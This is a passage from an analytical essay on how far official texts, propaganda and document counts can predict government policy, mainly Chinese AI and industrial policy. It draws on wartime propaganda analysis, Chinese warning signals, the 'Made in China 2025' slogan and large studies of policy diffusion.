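The 81 percent also covers more than predictions. It includes conclusions about Germany's situation and what its leaders already believed. Inferring that German leaders are worried about the Russian front is probably easier than predicting where they will attack. There is also no base rate. A careful newspaper reader might have got 60 percent of the same questions right, or 80 percent, and the analysts' skill would look very different in the two cases. George had been one of the wartime analysts, so he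 was assessing his own group's work.

Even so, his study supports the limited claim that people who read a tightly controlled press every day and have good files can often infer what its controllers are thinking.

### Reading Moscow and Beijing

After the war, American analysts turned to the communist press. Kremlinology, the practice of inferring Soviet politics from public clues, depended on the idea that leaders also used newspapers to communicate with lower officials. Myron Rush, a former FBIS analyst, called this "esoteric communication", meaning text whose deepest meaning only some readers can grasp. According to FBIS, analysts who read this way helped to recognise early signs of the split between China and the Soviet Union.

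One of their best-documented successes came in the Korean War. On November 1, 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops entered North Korea, analysts at the monitoring service concluded that at least 100,000 were there. Other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". The analysts relied solely on what they considered a very unusual Chinese propaganda campaign, and Terrazas judges their estimate fairly accurate. They were estimating something that had already happened, but their work was valuable because the rest of the government had badly underestimated the Chinese force.

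In the same war, the United States failed to anticipate China's intervention in October, even though China had issued public warnings that summer and autumn to try to keep American troops away from its border. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, Godwin and Miller (2013) studied these warnings and others up to 2004. By their account, a Foreign Ministry spokesman's remark at a press briefing carries less authority than a formal ministry statement, which carries less than a statement from the government itself. In *People's Daily*, an article signed "commentator" carries less authority than an editorial.

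The wording has its own scale of severity. "Playing with fire" is near the bottom, and "China's forbearance has limits" is more serious. The most serious is the formula that China won't attack unless attacked, but will certainly counterattack if it is. Godwin and Miller advise analysts to watch both scales, but to give priority to "the authority of the source, not the themes themselves", because minor commentators use many of the same phrases. A program that only counted uses of "playing with fire" would give a minor commentator the same weight as the Foreign Ministry.

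Both scales rose before China attacked Vietnam in 1979:

| Date | Source | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 26, 1978 | Local officials | Protest about a border incident |
| November 7 | Foreign Ministry | China has "exercised the greatest restraint and forbearance" |
| November 10 | *People's Daily* editorial | Vietnam should not "turn a deaf ear to China's warnings" |
| December 13 | Foreign Ministry | "there is a limit to China's forbearance and restraint" |
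| December 25 | *People's Daily* editorial | "Don't complain later that we did not give you clear warning" |
| February 17, 1979 | Chinese government | China is "forced to counterattack" |

Godwin and Miller think that the November 10 editorial signalled that China was prepared to use force, and that the December 25 editorial showed it had decided to. The editorials appeared 99 and 54 days before China attacked. Godwin and Miller wrote decades later, but FBIS describes how analysts searched their files in December 1978 and found that China was using threats against Vietnam that it hadn't used since its war with India in 1962. There were also warnings outside the newspapers. Vietnam launched its full-scale invasion of Cambodia, which China opposed, at about the time of the second editorial, and Deng Xiaoping spoke openly in Washington of teaching Vietnam a lesson.

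Software could now run that search of the files in seconds, so expert reading and machine reading overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Deciding which earlier cases are comparable is harder. In 1971 China issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in its airspace. None of the previous 495 had led to retaliation, so an analyst using that base rate could safely assume that this one wouldn't either, despite its alarming wording.

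### Loud warnings without an attack

In July 1999 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described the island's relationship with China as one between states. Godwin and Miller judge China's response the sharpest since the end of the Cold War. On August 10 *People's Daily* revived the byline "Observer", a highly authoritative format that had not been used since the 1960s. The paper published six commentator articles between September 7 and 16, while senior generals promised to defend Chinese sovereignty. The warnings then subsided, and China never used force. An analyst who had concluded from the Vietnam case that increasingly authoritative and sharply worded warnings lead to war would have wrongly predicted one.

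Godwin and Miller discuss nine crises in which China used this system of warnings. China fought in four of them, in Korea, against India, on the Soviet border and against Vietnam. It stopped short of war over the American campaign in Vietnam and in four disputes over Taiwan, although in one of the Taiwan disputes it held military exercises and fired missiles into nearby waters. An analyst who predicted war every time would have been wrong in five of the nine cases.

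That count is a little unfair to the analysts, because the warnings were meant to prevent a war. If an opponent backs down, the forecast of an attack fails even though the analyst understood the threat correctly. Forecasts of regulation can fail the same way. A ministry that threatens to regulate chatbots may never issue the rule because companies change their products first. The nine cases also can't show how often such warnings lead to force, because Godwin and Miller started from well-known crises rather than from every warning China issued.

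Expert knowledge of this kind also goes out of date. The most authoritative kind of *People's Daily* article has disappeared, and more Chinese institutions now comment on foreign affairs. FBIS worried about a similar change in the Soviet Union in 1988, as Mikhail Gorbachev allowed more open debate. Analysts had treated an unusual article as a possible sign of a new policy or a dispute among leaders. Once editors could publish a wider range of opinions, such an article might only be one writer's view.

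### From warnings to AI rules

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan apply similar reading habits to AI. Their project at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, combines Chinese-language documents with fieldwork and data.

Singer and Sheehan read China's 2023 rules for generative AI partly through the list of agencies that signed them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, signed first. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, signed second, ahead of five other bodies. Signature order is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, so they took the commission's high place as a sign that economic growth had become more important relative to content control. Counting words in the rules would probably not have revealed this.

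They also compared drafts of China's AI rules. The April 2023 version required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, companies lobbied quietly, and the final July version was softer. Some of this evidence came from outside official documents. A reader who had only the April draft would have expected much stricter rules than China adopted.

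Singer and Sheehan use such evidence to build a theory of Chinese AI policy. In their theory, leaders loosen the rules and use technology to drive growth when they think China is technologically behind, and tighten control when they feel strong. A healthy economy makes it easier to tighten control.

Singer and Sheehan divide the period since 2017 into four eras. Until early 2020 the government spent heavily on AI and regulated it very little. It then cracked down on technology companies and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In November 2022 the release of ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind. Its economy was also weak, and regulators became more flexible. The fourth era began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to the best American ones. China was now technologically confident but economically weak, a combination they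 say it hadn't faced since 2017.

The theory is plausible, but Singer and Sheehan's own figures fit it only loosely. China's economy was growing at about 6.5 percent a year in the first era, when regulation was light. Growth fell to 2.3 percent in 2020, the year the crackdown began, and recovered to 8.4 percent only in 2021. Technological confidence matches the eras better, but they infer it partly from what leaders do, such as inviting AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, and leaders' behaviour is also what the theory is meant to explain. There were only two turning points before 2025, and many theories could fit both.

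### Checking the Carnegie account against later events

In a paper published on July 17, 2025, Singer and Sheehan described the "AI+" initiative as something closer to a "policy meme", a slogan that helps officials and companies mobilise resources, and "not a specific policy" with a plan of action and assigned responsibilities. Forty days later the State Council issued its "AI+" opinions, with numerical targets for 2027 and 2030. Singer and Sheehan had qualified their description with "so far", so this wasn't a failed forecast, but a company relying on the paper would have had no warning that a detailed national programme was weeks away.

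Their main prediction was that China might impose more control if its economy improved. They didn't say how much improvement would be enough, what would count as more control or how long it would take. They also saw early signs of tightening, including government screening of DeepSeek's investors and new rules on labelling AI-generated content, which were due to take effect that September. But the biggest AI document of the next few months, the "AI+" opinions, promoted adoption, as did the energy and manufacturing plans that followed. Someone who believes in the cycle could attribute this to the weak economy, but could also have attributed restrictive opinions to DeepSeek.

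Singer and Sheehan acknowledged this difficulty, writing that with technology and the economy pulling in different directions, Beijing's moves would be harder than ever to anticipate. Their account is more useful for showing which pressures matter than for predicting which will prevail.

A forecaster could make it testable by choosing a growth figure and a list of binding rules in advance. For example, they might predict that if growth exceeds 5.5 percent over the next four quarters, the Cyberspace Administration will issue at least two new binding AI rules in the following year. People could learn from that forecast even if it turned out to be wrong.

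### Do experts just remember their hits?

Sceptics suspect that experts have good reputations because they retell their successes and forget the rest, and there is some evidence for this. FBIS claimed in a memo that its analysts, using only propaganda, were often better at interpreting the media than colleagues with access to every kind of intelligence, but the memo gives no figures. Its two examples of reading Chinese warnings, from 1971 and 1978, are both successes. Its writer worked for FBIS and was proposing further research on the organisation's methods.

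Some of the other claims depend on hindsight. Terrazas describes internal reviews of old communist propaganda that concluded analysis would have predicted the Soviet bloc's break with Yugoslavia, perhaps several weeks ahead, and potentially the Berlin blockade too. But reviewers who already know about the break are more likely to notice cool remarks about Yugoslavia than similar remarks about countries that stayed in the bloc.

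People inside the CIA disagreed about how far to trust these readings. Its Office of Current Intelligence wanted propaganda analysts to describe only the nature and direction of propaganda, and called conclusions beyond that "dangerous". Sherman Kent, an influential figure in American intelligence analysis, found the analysts' work useful and recommended making it a permanent part of the intelligence process. Neither side seems to have scored a representative set of the analysts' forecasts to settle the argument.

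George's study is the best reply to the sceptics because he scored the analysts' mistakes as well as their successes. He could do this because the wartime analysts wrote down their inferences as they made them, and the German section published weekly reports from January 1943. FBIS knew of no comparable study of the analysts who covered other countries during the war. George's result also may not apply to other readers, since FBIS acknowledged that the skill was hard to teach and that some new analysts never learned it.

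Modern writing on Chinese AI policy is harder to score in this way. Singer and Sheehan's paper contains only a few statements about the future, mostly hedged with "may" or "could", and none gives a probability. If an analyst published a weekly list of dated inferences about China's AI ministries, readers could judge the analyst's accuracy after two or three years.

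## The case for doubting what official documents say

The Policy Change Index and expert reading both assume that a government uses its publications to prepare people for real policies. Sceptics point out that officials also write with foreign readers in mind, and that a government needs the public's cooperation for only some of its policies. It can subsidise a chip factory or fund military research by privately instructing a few officials and companies.

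### Cheap statements and shows of strength

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. A ministry that tells companies when a rule takes effect has no reason to lie, because it wants them to comply. But a government often has a reason to lie to a trade rival.

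In 2018 American officials were attacking Made in China 2025, a 2015 plan to make China a leader in ten manufacturing sectors. Chinese officials began telling diplomats that the parts that most angered other countries were only proposals by Chinese academics, according to a Reuters report, *Facing US blowback, Beijing softens ‘Made in China 2025’ message* (Free Malaysia Today, 2018). This was partly true. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff report for a commission that advises the US Congress, explains that an advisory body published the plan's 250 or so detailed targets after consulting 48 academics and more than 400 people from industry. The Chinese government calls the targets non-binding, but a vice premier had publicly endorsed them. A diplomat who believed the officials would have learned something about who drafted the targets but not that the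 leadership supported them.

Propaganda can also be useful to a government without persuading anyone. Haifeng Huang tested this on 598 Chinese internet users in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018). Three groups each saw a different piece of crude state propaganda: a gushing poem about Xi, an editorial attacking an outspoken property tycoon, or a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's New Year gala. A control group saw none. Everyone then answered questions about the country and its government, and about joining a "collective walk", well-known code for a protest.

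Overall, the propaganda worsened people's opinion of the state but made them slightly less willing to protest, by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang's explanation is that a state able to force such material on everyone must be powerful, so protesting looks hopeless. But Huang didn't ask people how powerful they thought the state was. People might just have become more careful about what they admitted, although that wouldn't explain why they criticised the state more.

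Huang's experiment suggests that the propaganda spending Chan and Zhong cite may serve to intimidate people rather than persuade them. If so, a burst of articles in *People's Daily* wouldn't necessarily mean that the leadership was preparing people for a new policy. This weakens the argument for the Policy Change Index but doesn't refute it, because the same newspaper can publish both articles that intimidate readers and articles that explain a coming policy.

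### Vague on purpose

Sometimes an official text doesn't reveal what a government will do because the government hasn't decided. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, sorts directives from China's central leadership into black, red and grey. Black directives clearly endorse something, red ones clearly forbid it, and grey ones are ambiguous about what officials may do or openly encourage them to experiment. In Ang's account, grey directives let local governments experiment, and the leadership can later issue a black directive to spread what worked.

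A 1979 State Council directive neither endorsed nor banned collective enterprises in the countryside, and told local governments to find solutions that suited local conditions. The enterprises did very well. In 1984 the State Council explicitly endorsed them, and their number jumped across the country. Even an expert reader could hardly have predicted this from the 1979 text, since the enterprises' success surprised China's own leaders, including Deng Xiaoping.

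Ang used 184 keywords and a clustering program to classify 4,923 central directives from 1978 to 2017. About 43 percent were neutral, mostly routine notices. Another 23 percent were grey, or vague, and 34 percent were black or red, which are clear orders. Many China specialists had assumed that vague directives were more common than clear ones. But AI falls under what Ang calls new industries, where 59 percent of non-neutral directives were grey, the highest share of any policy area. In Xi's first five years the share was 71 percent, and no directives on new industries were red. The crackdown on technology companies began three years after Ang's data end.

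Anyone who extrapolated from those directives would have expected the lenient treatment to continue. Ang's theory suggests the more cautious forecast that a vague policy is provisional and that a change to clear wording means the leadership has decided. It doesn't predict when the change will come or whether the new directive will be black or red.

### Dropping a slogan and keeping the policy

A government can also keep a policy but stop mentioning it. Eliot Chen, in *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, counted more than 1,400 articles that mentioned the plan in *People's Daily* and Xinhua, the state news agency, from 2015 to 2017. Coverage almost stopped on May 17, 2018, two weeks after trade talks with the United States ended without a deal, and only about 40 articles appeared over the next year. A leaked official order from June barred the media from reporting on the plan. Three state media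 journalists told Reuters about similar instructions, but two others said they had received none.

More authoritative documents changed too. The premier's work report had featured Made in China 2025 for three years. In March 2019 Li Keqiang left it out but still promoted many of the same industries, as China-US Focus' *Beijing Drops Contentious ‘Made in China 2025’ Slogan, but Policy Remains* (2019) reported. The slogan also disappeared from guidance to local governments, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing no longer requires local governments to work on ‘Made in China’*. The 2016 version of that guidance had set up a special fund for the plan.

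But the government kept supporting these industries. Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, found that tax benefits for innovation grew by an average of 28.8 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, which would multiply them by about 2.75 over those four years. Blaugher and colleagues point to new technical roadmaps in 2019 and 2023, and to a third round of the state chip fund, which raised $47.5 billion in 2024. The roadmaps are better evidence than the tax benefits, because they revised the plan's own targets, while the tax benefits can also go to companies outside the ten sectors.

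When China largely stopped mentioning its slogan "Made in China 2025", Donald Trump wrongly concluded that it had dropped the policy. "China got rid of their China '25 because I found it very insulting," he told American media, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. A program that counted mentions of the slogan would have produced the same error, because they fell by more than 90 percent from their earlier yearly average.

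People who looked beyond the slogan understood the policy better. In June 2018 a Western diplomat told Reuters, "They won't stop doing it," and MERICS's *Evolving Made in China 2025* judged a year later that Beijing's aims hadn't changed. Chen found that "core technology", a phrase closely associated with the plan, became more common in the same official media. Use of the slogan itself rose slightly in May 2019, after another round of trade talks collapsed. Its frequency seems to have been a better guide to relations with Washington than to industrial policy.

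### The missing law on military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's strategy for getting its companies and researchers to support its military. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and the United States later responded with visa and investment restrictions. Ho's *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* reported that the premier's work report omitted the strategy in 2020 for the first time since 2014. The legislature's five-year plan, published in September 2023, left out a proposed Military-Civil Fusion Development Law that had been in the previous plan.

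The legislature gave no reason that outsiders could check. NPC Observer suggested that the leadership might have put the provisions in several other laws, such as a planned space law, to avoid attention abroad. Alternatively, the bill might still be on the agenda under a general heading for defence legislation. Six other unfinished bills disappeared from the plan, and NPC Observer had ordinary explanations for most. For instance, a property tax law was waiting for pilot schemes that hadn't started, and a revised grassland law could become part of an environmental code. So a missing bill isn't much evidence of concealment by itself.

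Other evidence makes concealment more likely. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026) points out that the Party's charter still listed the strategy after its 2022 revision, and that at least one provincial fusion office was still operating in 2025. Guangdong's 2021 five-year plan contained almost nothing on fusion, but an appendix mentioned a separate five-year fusion plan, which the province never released. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found 18 companies that had deleted the words "military-civil fusion" from the name of a state fund that invested in them, or replaced the words with asterisks.

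Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and Building of China's Strategic Power*, thinks that Beijing replaced military-civil fusion with a more ambitious policy, national strategic integration, and kept the new term obscure until 2022, probably to avoid foreign scrutiny. Whether or not that is right, a forecast that the military would stop working with outside organisations would have been wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 1,560 organisations won AI-related contracts from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024, although that total doesn't show how many were civilian.

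The clearest example of an omission is Xi's July 2013 speech to the Politburo on maritime power. Xinhua published only a summary, which didn't mention the navy's role. Xiamen University then posted the full text by mistake, and it included a call to speed up naval modernisation. *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion* concludes that it is unwise to compare one version of a state document with the next. The five-year plans of 2016 and 2026 have a section on defending China's maritime rights and the 2021 plan doesn't, yet China became more aggressive towards the Philippines in the years between.

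Analysts who followed this advice would have to give up much of what software and expert readers do. The advice goes too far, because much of the article's own evidence comes from official charters, appendices and websites. But forecasters who treat a mention as evidence of a policy, and silence as evidence of a hidden one, risk making claims that no document could disprove. Budgets, staff and contracts can help show whether a policy still exists.

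### Who became a Little Giant?

Published rules are easier to test than silence, because an analyst can compare them with who actually benefits. García-Herrero and Krystyanczuk (2024), in *How Does China Conduct Industrial Policy*, made this comparison for the Little Giants programme, an offshoot of Made in China 2025 that gives selected smaller companies subsidies, cheaper loans and other help. Provinces review the applications, and the industry ministry, MIIT, makes the final choice. The government has never said which companies benefit from Made in China 2025, but it has published the names of more than 12,000 Little Giants in five batches.

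The programme has four numerical criteria. A company's liabilities can't exceed 70 percent of its assets, and its main business has to bring in more than 70 percent of its revenue. Revenue or profit must have grown by an average of 10 percent over two years, or 5 percent in the later batches. Research has to average 3 percent of spending, or 6 percent for the smaller applicants. García-Herrero and Krystyanczuk needed financial statements to check these criteria, so they studied only listed companies. Their figures imply a sample of 743 Little Giants and 1,934 other companies.

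More than 90 percent of the Little Giants met the criteria for debt, growth and research, but only about 25 percent met the main-business rule, compared with nearly all of the other companies. The researchers estimated that companies that concentrated on their main business had a lower chance of selection in four of the five batches. Smaller companies had a higher chance in every batch. Past subsidies, which aren't among the criteria, raised a company's chance in three.

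García-Herrero and Krystyanczuk conclude from this that deeds generally don't follow words, which seems too strong. Debt and growth made little difference to a company's chances, as one would expect if officials treat those criteria as minimums that most listed companies meet. The real discrepancy is in the main-business rule. Officials may accept diversified companies that do well on everything else, or they may be supporting companies outside the sectors they claim to target, and the study can't show which. The gap is so large that the financial statements may also use a different definition of "main business" from the ministry's.

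The sample also has problems. Listed companies make up only about 6 percent of all Little Giants, and the paper's count of them rises from 630 to 743 even though the steps it describes could only remove companies. Even so, a forecaster who applied the published rules to these companies would have wrongly ruled out about three quarters of those that got support.

### Is China pursuing general AI?

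Readers can also draw opposite conclusions from a public and fairly detailed document. CSET's introduction to its translation of the State Council's August 2025 "AI+" opinions describes a policy of "accelerated adoption of AI across virtually every industry". In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) interprets the same opinions as evidence that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

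Much of Johnson's evidence comes from other documents. China's 2017 AI plan included "general artificial intelligence" models in its research agenda. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and its 2023 measures called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Shanghai launched its own AGI programme in April 2025. Johnson sees the "AI+" opinions as the next step, citing their support for AI agents, large models for science and "AI-native enterprises".

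However, none of the phrases Johnson quotes from the opinions mentions AGI, and Johnson calls the capabilities they describe "AGI-adjacent". The numerical targets for 2027 and 2030 measure how widely people use smart devices and agents, so China could meet them without building the most advanced models. The city programmes do mention AGI, but in Ang's terms they could be local experiments that the central government hasn't endorsed.

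The two readings lead to different forecasts. If China mainly wants adoption, it should issue more plans for individual industries and more subsidies for companies that use AI. If it wants AGI, it should also concentrate money and computing power on a few leading laboratories. Johnson predicted more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. The energy, manufacturing and software plans that followed the opinions fit the adoption reading well, but they are also consistent with Johnson's view that China will spread AI through the economy and pursue AGI together. A national target for model capability would be better evidence for that view, and several more years of industry plans without one would be evidence against it.

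### Why the texts still matter to officials

Officials who receive a vague or self-serving text still have to act on it. A county leader may not know how seriously Beijing takes a target, but ignoring it is risky if it counts in performance reviews. Ang cites a 2011 directive that capped China's annual water use at 670 billion cubic metres. The central government divided the cap into quotas, included them in officials' evaluations and threatened to punish violations. A forecaster could expect officials to respond to that directive whether or not Beijing cared about water.

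Some evidence suggests that plans have this effect more generally. García-Herrero and Krystyanczuk cite one study that found state-owned companies in industries favoured by five-year plans had much easier access to finance, and another that found promoted industries had higher output. The output result is less convincing, because planners may have chosen industries that were already growing. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) used millions of policy documents to show that tighter central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at a real economic cost. Officials would have had little reason to accept that cost if they thought central texts were just for show.

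Made in China 2025 also supports the reply to the sceptics. According to Blaugher and colleagues, China broadly met its targets in about half of the sectors, although it was already on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment. Someone who believed the plan in 2015 and ignored the later silence about it would have forecast the direction of Chinese industrial policy fairly well.

Fear of punishment doesn't always make officials carry out a policy's aims. FPRI's *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024) found that strict penalties had led local officials to concentrate on documenting procedures rather than solving problems, and to swing between paralysis and overcompliance. In 2010 Philip Huang argued in *Modern China* that Beijing's goal of a state that serves the public would remain "empty talk" unless the government overhauled how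 it evaluated officials.

Forecasters therefore need to find out which targets count in those evaluations. Even those targets may be more useful for predicting what officials will report than what will actually change. For example, if Beijing judges provinces on the 70 percent target for smart devices and AI agents, provincial officials might reach it by counting every phone with a voice assistant.

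## Do mentions of AI rise before governments act, or after?

An official text can help a forecaster only if it changes before the policy does. In Chinese AI policy, the order varies. The premier proposed the "AI+" initiative seventeen months before the State Council turned it into a programme, while the rules on generative AI came after ChatGPT. The number of documents that mention AI seems mostly to rise after decisions, because local governments keep repeating a central policy for years.

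### Testing which came first

The test compares a measure of text over time, such as the share of documents mentioning AI in each quarter, with a dated record of actions, such as new binding rules. The analyst shifts the text series forwards and backwards in time to find the best match. If mentions best match the rules that come two quarters later, the text leads by six months. If they best match rules from two quarters earlier, officials are writing about something the government has already done.

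A good fit isn't enough, because policy has momentum of its own. A regulator that issued AI rules last year already has the staff and legal powers to issue more. The analyst therefore makes two forecasts, one from past actions alone and one that adds the text:

action in year *t* = *a* + *b* × action in year *t*−1

action in year *t* = *a* + *b* × action in year *t*−1 + *c* × text in year *t*−1

The text is useful only if the second forecast has smaller errors, preferably in years that the analyst didn't use to estimate *a*, *b* and *c*. Reversing the comparison shows whether past actions help to predict the text. Economists call this a test of Granger causality, but it shows only that one series helps to predict another. For example, ChatGPT could have caused both a rise in mentions and a new set of rules, with the mentions coming first because a speech takes less time to write than a regulation.

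A series that rises every year will correlate with almost any other rising series at almost any time lag, so analysts usually compare changes from one period to the next.

The MERICS figures on the share of documents that mention AI allow a crude version of the test. One method predicts final, binding AI rules for any year that follows a rise in that share. Because the share has risen consistently since 2015, this method predicts rules every year from 2017 to 2025. A second method ignores the documents and predicts that each year will repeat the last. The test assumes that there were no such rules from 2016 to 2020, because regulation was minimal until early 2020 and the first final rules on the MERICS timeline date from December 2021.

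The analyst who relies on documents is right in four of the nine years, or three if the 2025 labelling measures don't count as AI rules. The rival is right in six or seven, but misses 2021, when the rules began, and 2024, when they paused, which are the years a forecaster would most like to get right. The analyst who relies on documents gets 2021 right only by predicting rules every year.

Yearly figures also don't show the order of events within a year. A speech from February 2023 calling for generative AI rules adds as much to the annual share as a city notice from October that cites the rules of July.

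### From "Internet Plus" to "AI+"

In China, AI appeared in a government policy paper two years before it had a national plan, but a reader at the time would have had little reason to pick it out. The 2015 paper set out "Internet Plus", a strategy for moving offline businesses online, and AI was only the 11th sub-item, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Carnegie Endowment traces the 2017 AI plan to a wider economic strategy that included supply-side reform and Made in China 2025, so documents about the economy may have been a better guide than mentions of AI. There was also an outside event between the paper and the plan, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016.

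The generative AI rules followed an outside shock more clearly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Baidu announced a Chinese rival in March 2023. The Cyberspace Administration responded with draft rules in April, which gave companies three months' notice before it issued the final rules in July.

Older documents were more useful for predicting what form the rules would take. In August 2022 China opened an online portal for registering recommendation algorithms, which MERICS calls the origin of the licensing system later used for chatbots. The April draft also built on the November 2022 rules for synthetic content. In December 2022, someone who knew these documents could have guessed which agency would regulate chatbots and roughly how, but they would have needed the news about ChatGPT to guess when.

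"AI+" is the strongest example of government documents mentioning a policy before the government acted, but new state-backed funding began well before the State Council published its opinions. China launched a 60-billion-yuan state-backed venture capital fund for AI in January 2025, and by March it was preparing to direct a 1-trillion-yuan guidance fund to advanced technology companies. If the new funding counts as the policy shift, and if the AI fund was connected to "AI+", the lead time from the premier's March 2024 proposal was ten months rather than seventeen.

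The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* reported that the draft plan for 2026 to 2030 mentioned AI 52 times, compared with 11 in the 2021 plan. But the draft appeared more than six months after the State Council's opinions, so the increase mostly reflected a decision the government had already published. Five-year plans are also too infrequent to show whether mentions rose before or after most government actions. China issued its rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI between the 2021 plan and the new draft.

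The opinions themselves were a good guide to the plan. Before the plan appeared, MERICS made the fairly safe prediction that the opinions would set the tone for AI policy under it. The prediction was correct, as the draft plan made "AI+" a top national priority.

| Policy step | Earlier official text | Gap | Outside event before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | "Internet Plus" paper, 2015 | About two years | AlphaGo's victory, 2016 |
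| Final generative AI rules, July 2023 | Draft rules, April 2023 | Three months | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| "AI+" opinions, August 2025 | Premier's work report, March 2024 | Seventeen months | DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | "AI+" opinions, August 2025 | Over six months | None obvious |

The gaps range from three months to two years, which is too wide to predict when the next step will come. The table also starts from steps that happened and matches them to earlier texts, so it leaves out any proposals that the government made and then dropped. It therefore can't show how often such texts are false alarms.

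### Why copying inflates the count

Much of the rise in AI documents may be repetition. China has 31 provincial-level governments and, below them, 333 prefectures. If each publishes one document to carry out a central AI policy, a single decision produces 365 documents, counting the central policy itself.

Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, describe Chinese directives as often reissued and routinely paraphrased. They paired earlier directives with later ones to see whether and how the policy had changed. Most naturally occurring pairs either concerned different subjects or continued the same policy without material change. They had to search specifically for pairs in which a government had expanded, narrowed or reversed a policy to get enough of them.

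When local governments copy a national policy, an old decision can look like the start of a new one. Suppose Beijing announces one AI policy in 2024, ten cities copy it in 2025 and thirty more do so in 2026. The number of documents each year goes from 1 to 10 to 30, and an analyst might conclude that a major new policy is coming. Counting only the first appearance of each policy gives 1, 0 and 0, which shows that the decision came in 2024.

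Luo and colleagues counted the first appearances of policies across 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports. They began with prefectures' annual work reports from 2004 to 2020, which review the past year's policies and set out plans for the next. They used only the reviews, to exclude ideas that nobody had carried out. After removing filler words such as "enhance" and "further", they extracted the names of possible policies. Research assistants checked each name, and the researchers then used ChatGPT-4o to assess whether it could stand alone as a policy. For example, "Promoting Environmental Protection" was too vague, but the "river chief scheme" passed.

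A search program then looked for each name in policy documents going back to 1980. The first document that contains a name gives the policy's date and place of origin, and later documents show where it spread. The database keeps documents that governments have since cancelled, so the history includes abandoned policies.

This produced 115,679 distinct policies. On average, each one appeared in documents from about 23 government bodies, so counting documents would greatly exaggerate the number of decisions. Policies also spread slowly, taking an average of 5.4 years to reach half of the places that eventually adopted them and 9.5 years to reach all of them. At that pace, the 2017 AI plan would still be producing new local documents at the end of 2026. Provincial AI plans spread faster at first, but mentions would probably have kept rising for some years even if Beijing had made no further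 decisions about AI.

Luo and colleagues checked whether their results depended on what they counted as one policy. Dividing broad policies by subject gave 651,488 policies, merging similar ones gave 101,966, and taking names from document titles gave 167,705. The main findings held each time, so they are less likely to come from one arbitrary definition. The check doesn't measure how often the search matched a name to the wrong policy.

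First appearances have their own problems as a forecasting tool. A renamed policy looks new, so "AI+" would seem to begin in 2024 even though AI had been part of "Internet Plus" nine years earlier. The names also come from reports written up to 2020, so using the full list to test forecasts for 2010 would leak later information into the test. And because every policy on the list was carried out somewhere, the data can't be used to measure how often governments announce a policy and then do nothing.

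### Local policies as early signs

In the same data, Luo and colleagues found that 82 percent of the policies started with local governments. About 26 percent of these later became national policies or centrally led experiments, and the central government took an average of 5.7 years to get involved.

By these figures, an analyst who treated every new local policy as a sign of national policy would have a long lead time, but about three quarters of the signals would be false alarms. The true share of false alarms could be somewhat lower, because some recent local policies may still become national. This base rate covers policies on subjects from education to waste disposal, and it may be different for AI.

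With no other information, a forecaster might, for example, give Beijing's 2023 measures on artificial general intelligence about a one in four chance of central adoption, and expect it around the end of 2028 if it happens. The measures' relevance to national aims is disputed, and this estimate would be a better starting point than assuming that a city programme reveals the national plan.

Policies spread to other places 41.6 percent more slowly after the local leader who had started them left office. Luo and colleagues think this is because leaders promote their own policies elsewhere while they can still get credit for them. Anyone forecasting the spread of a city's AI programme therefore has reason to track whether the official who started it is still in office.

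### More copying since 2013

Before 2013, a typical central policy reached about ten prefectures within three years. Since then, the number has nearly tripled, while local policies have continued to reach about five. Central policies' share of prefectures' policies has also risen, from around 30 percent to 42 percent. Luo and colleagues found that the wording of local documents has become about twice as similar to the central originals, even when generic slogans are excluded.

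This change makes it harder to compare document counts over time. If each central decision now leads to almost three times as many local adoptions, mentions of AI could rise without more central decisions. MERICS reports the share of all documents that mention AI, which removes part of the problem because other subjects spread faster too. But the share would still rise if local governments copied AI policies more readily than other policies.

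Luo and colleagues attribute the change to how officials were promoted. Before 2013, officials who were early with policies that later spread widely were more likely to be promoted. Afterwards that advantage disappeared, and promotion favoured officials who quickly adopted central policies. The researchers also found that simple yearly measures, such as the number of central documents, largely hid the shift towards centralisation.

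The other very large study, *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025), also found a turning point in 2013. It used language models to identify industrial policies in 3 million central, provincial and city documents from 2000 to 2022. Industrial policies are measures that favour particular industries or activities to change the long-term structure of the economy.

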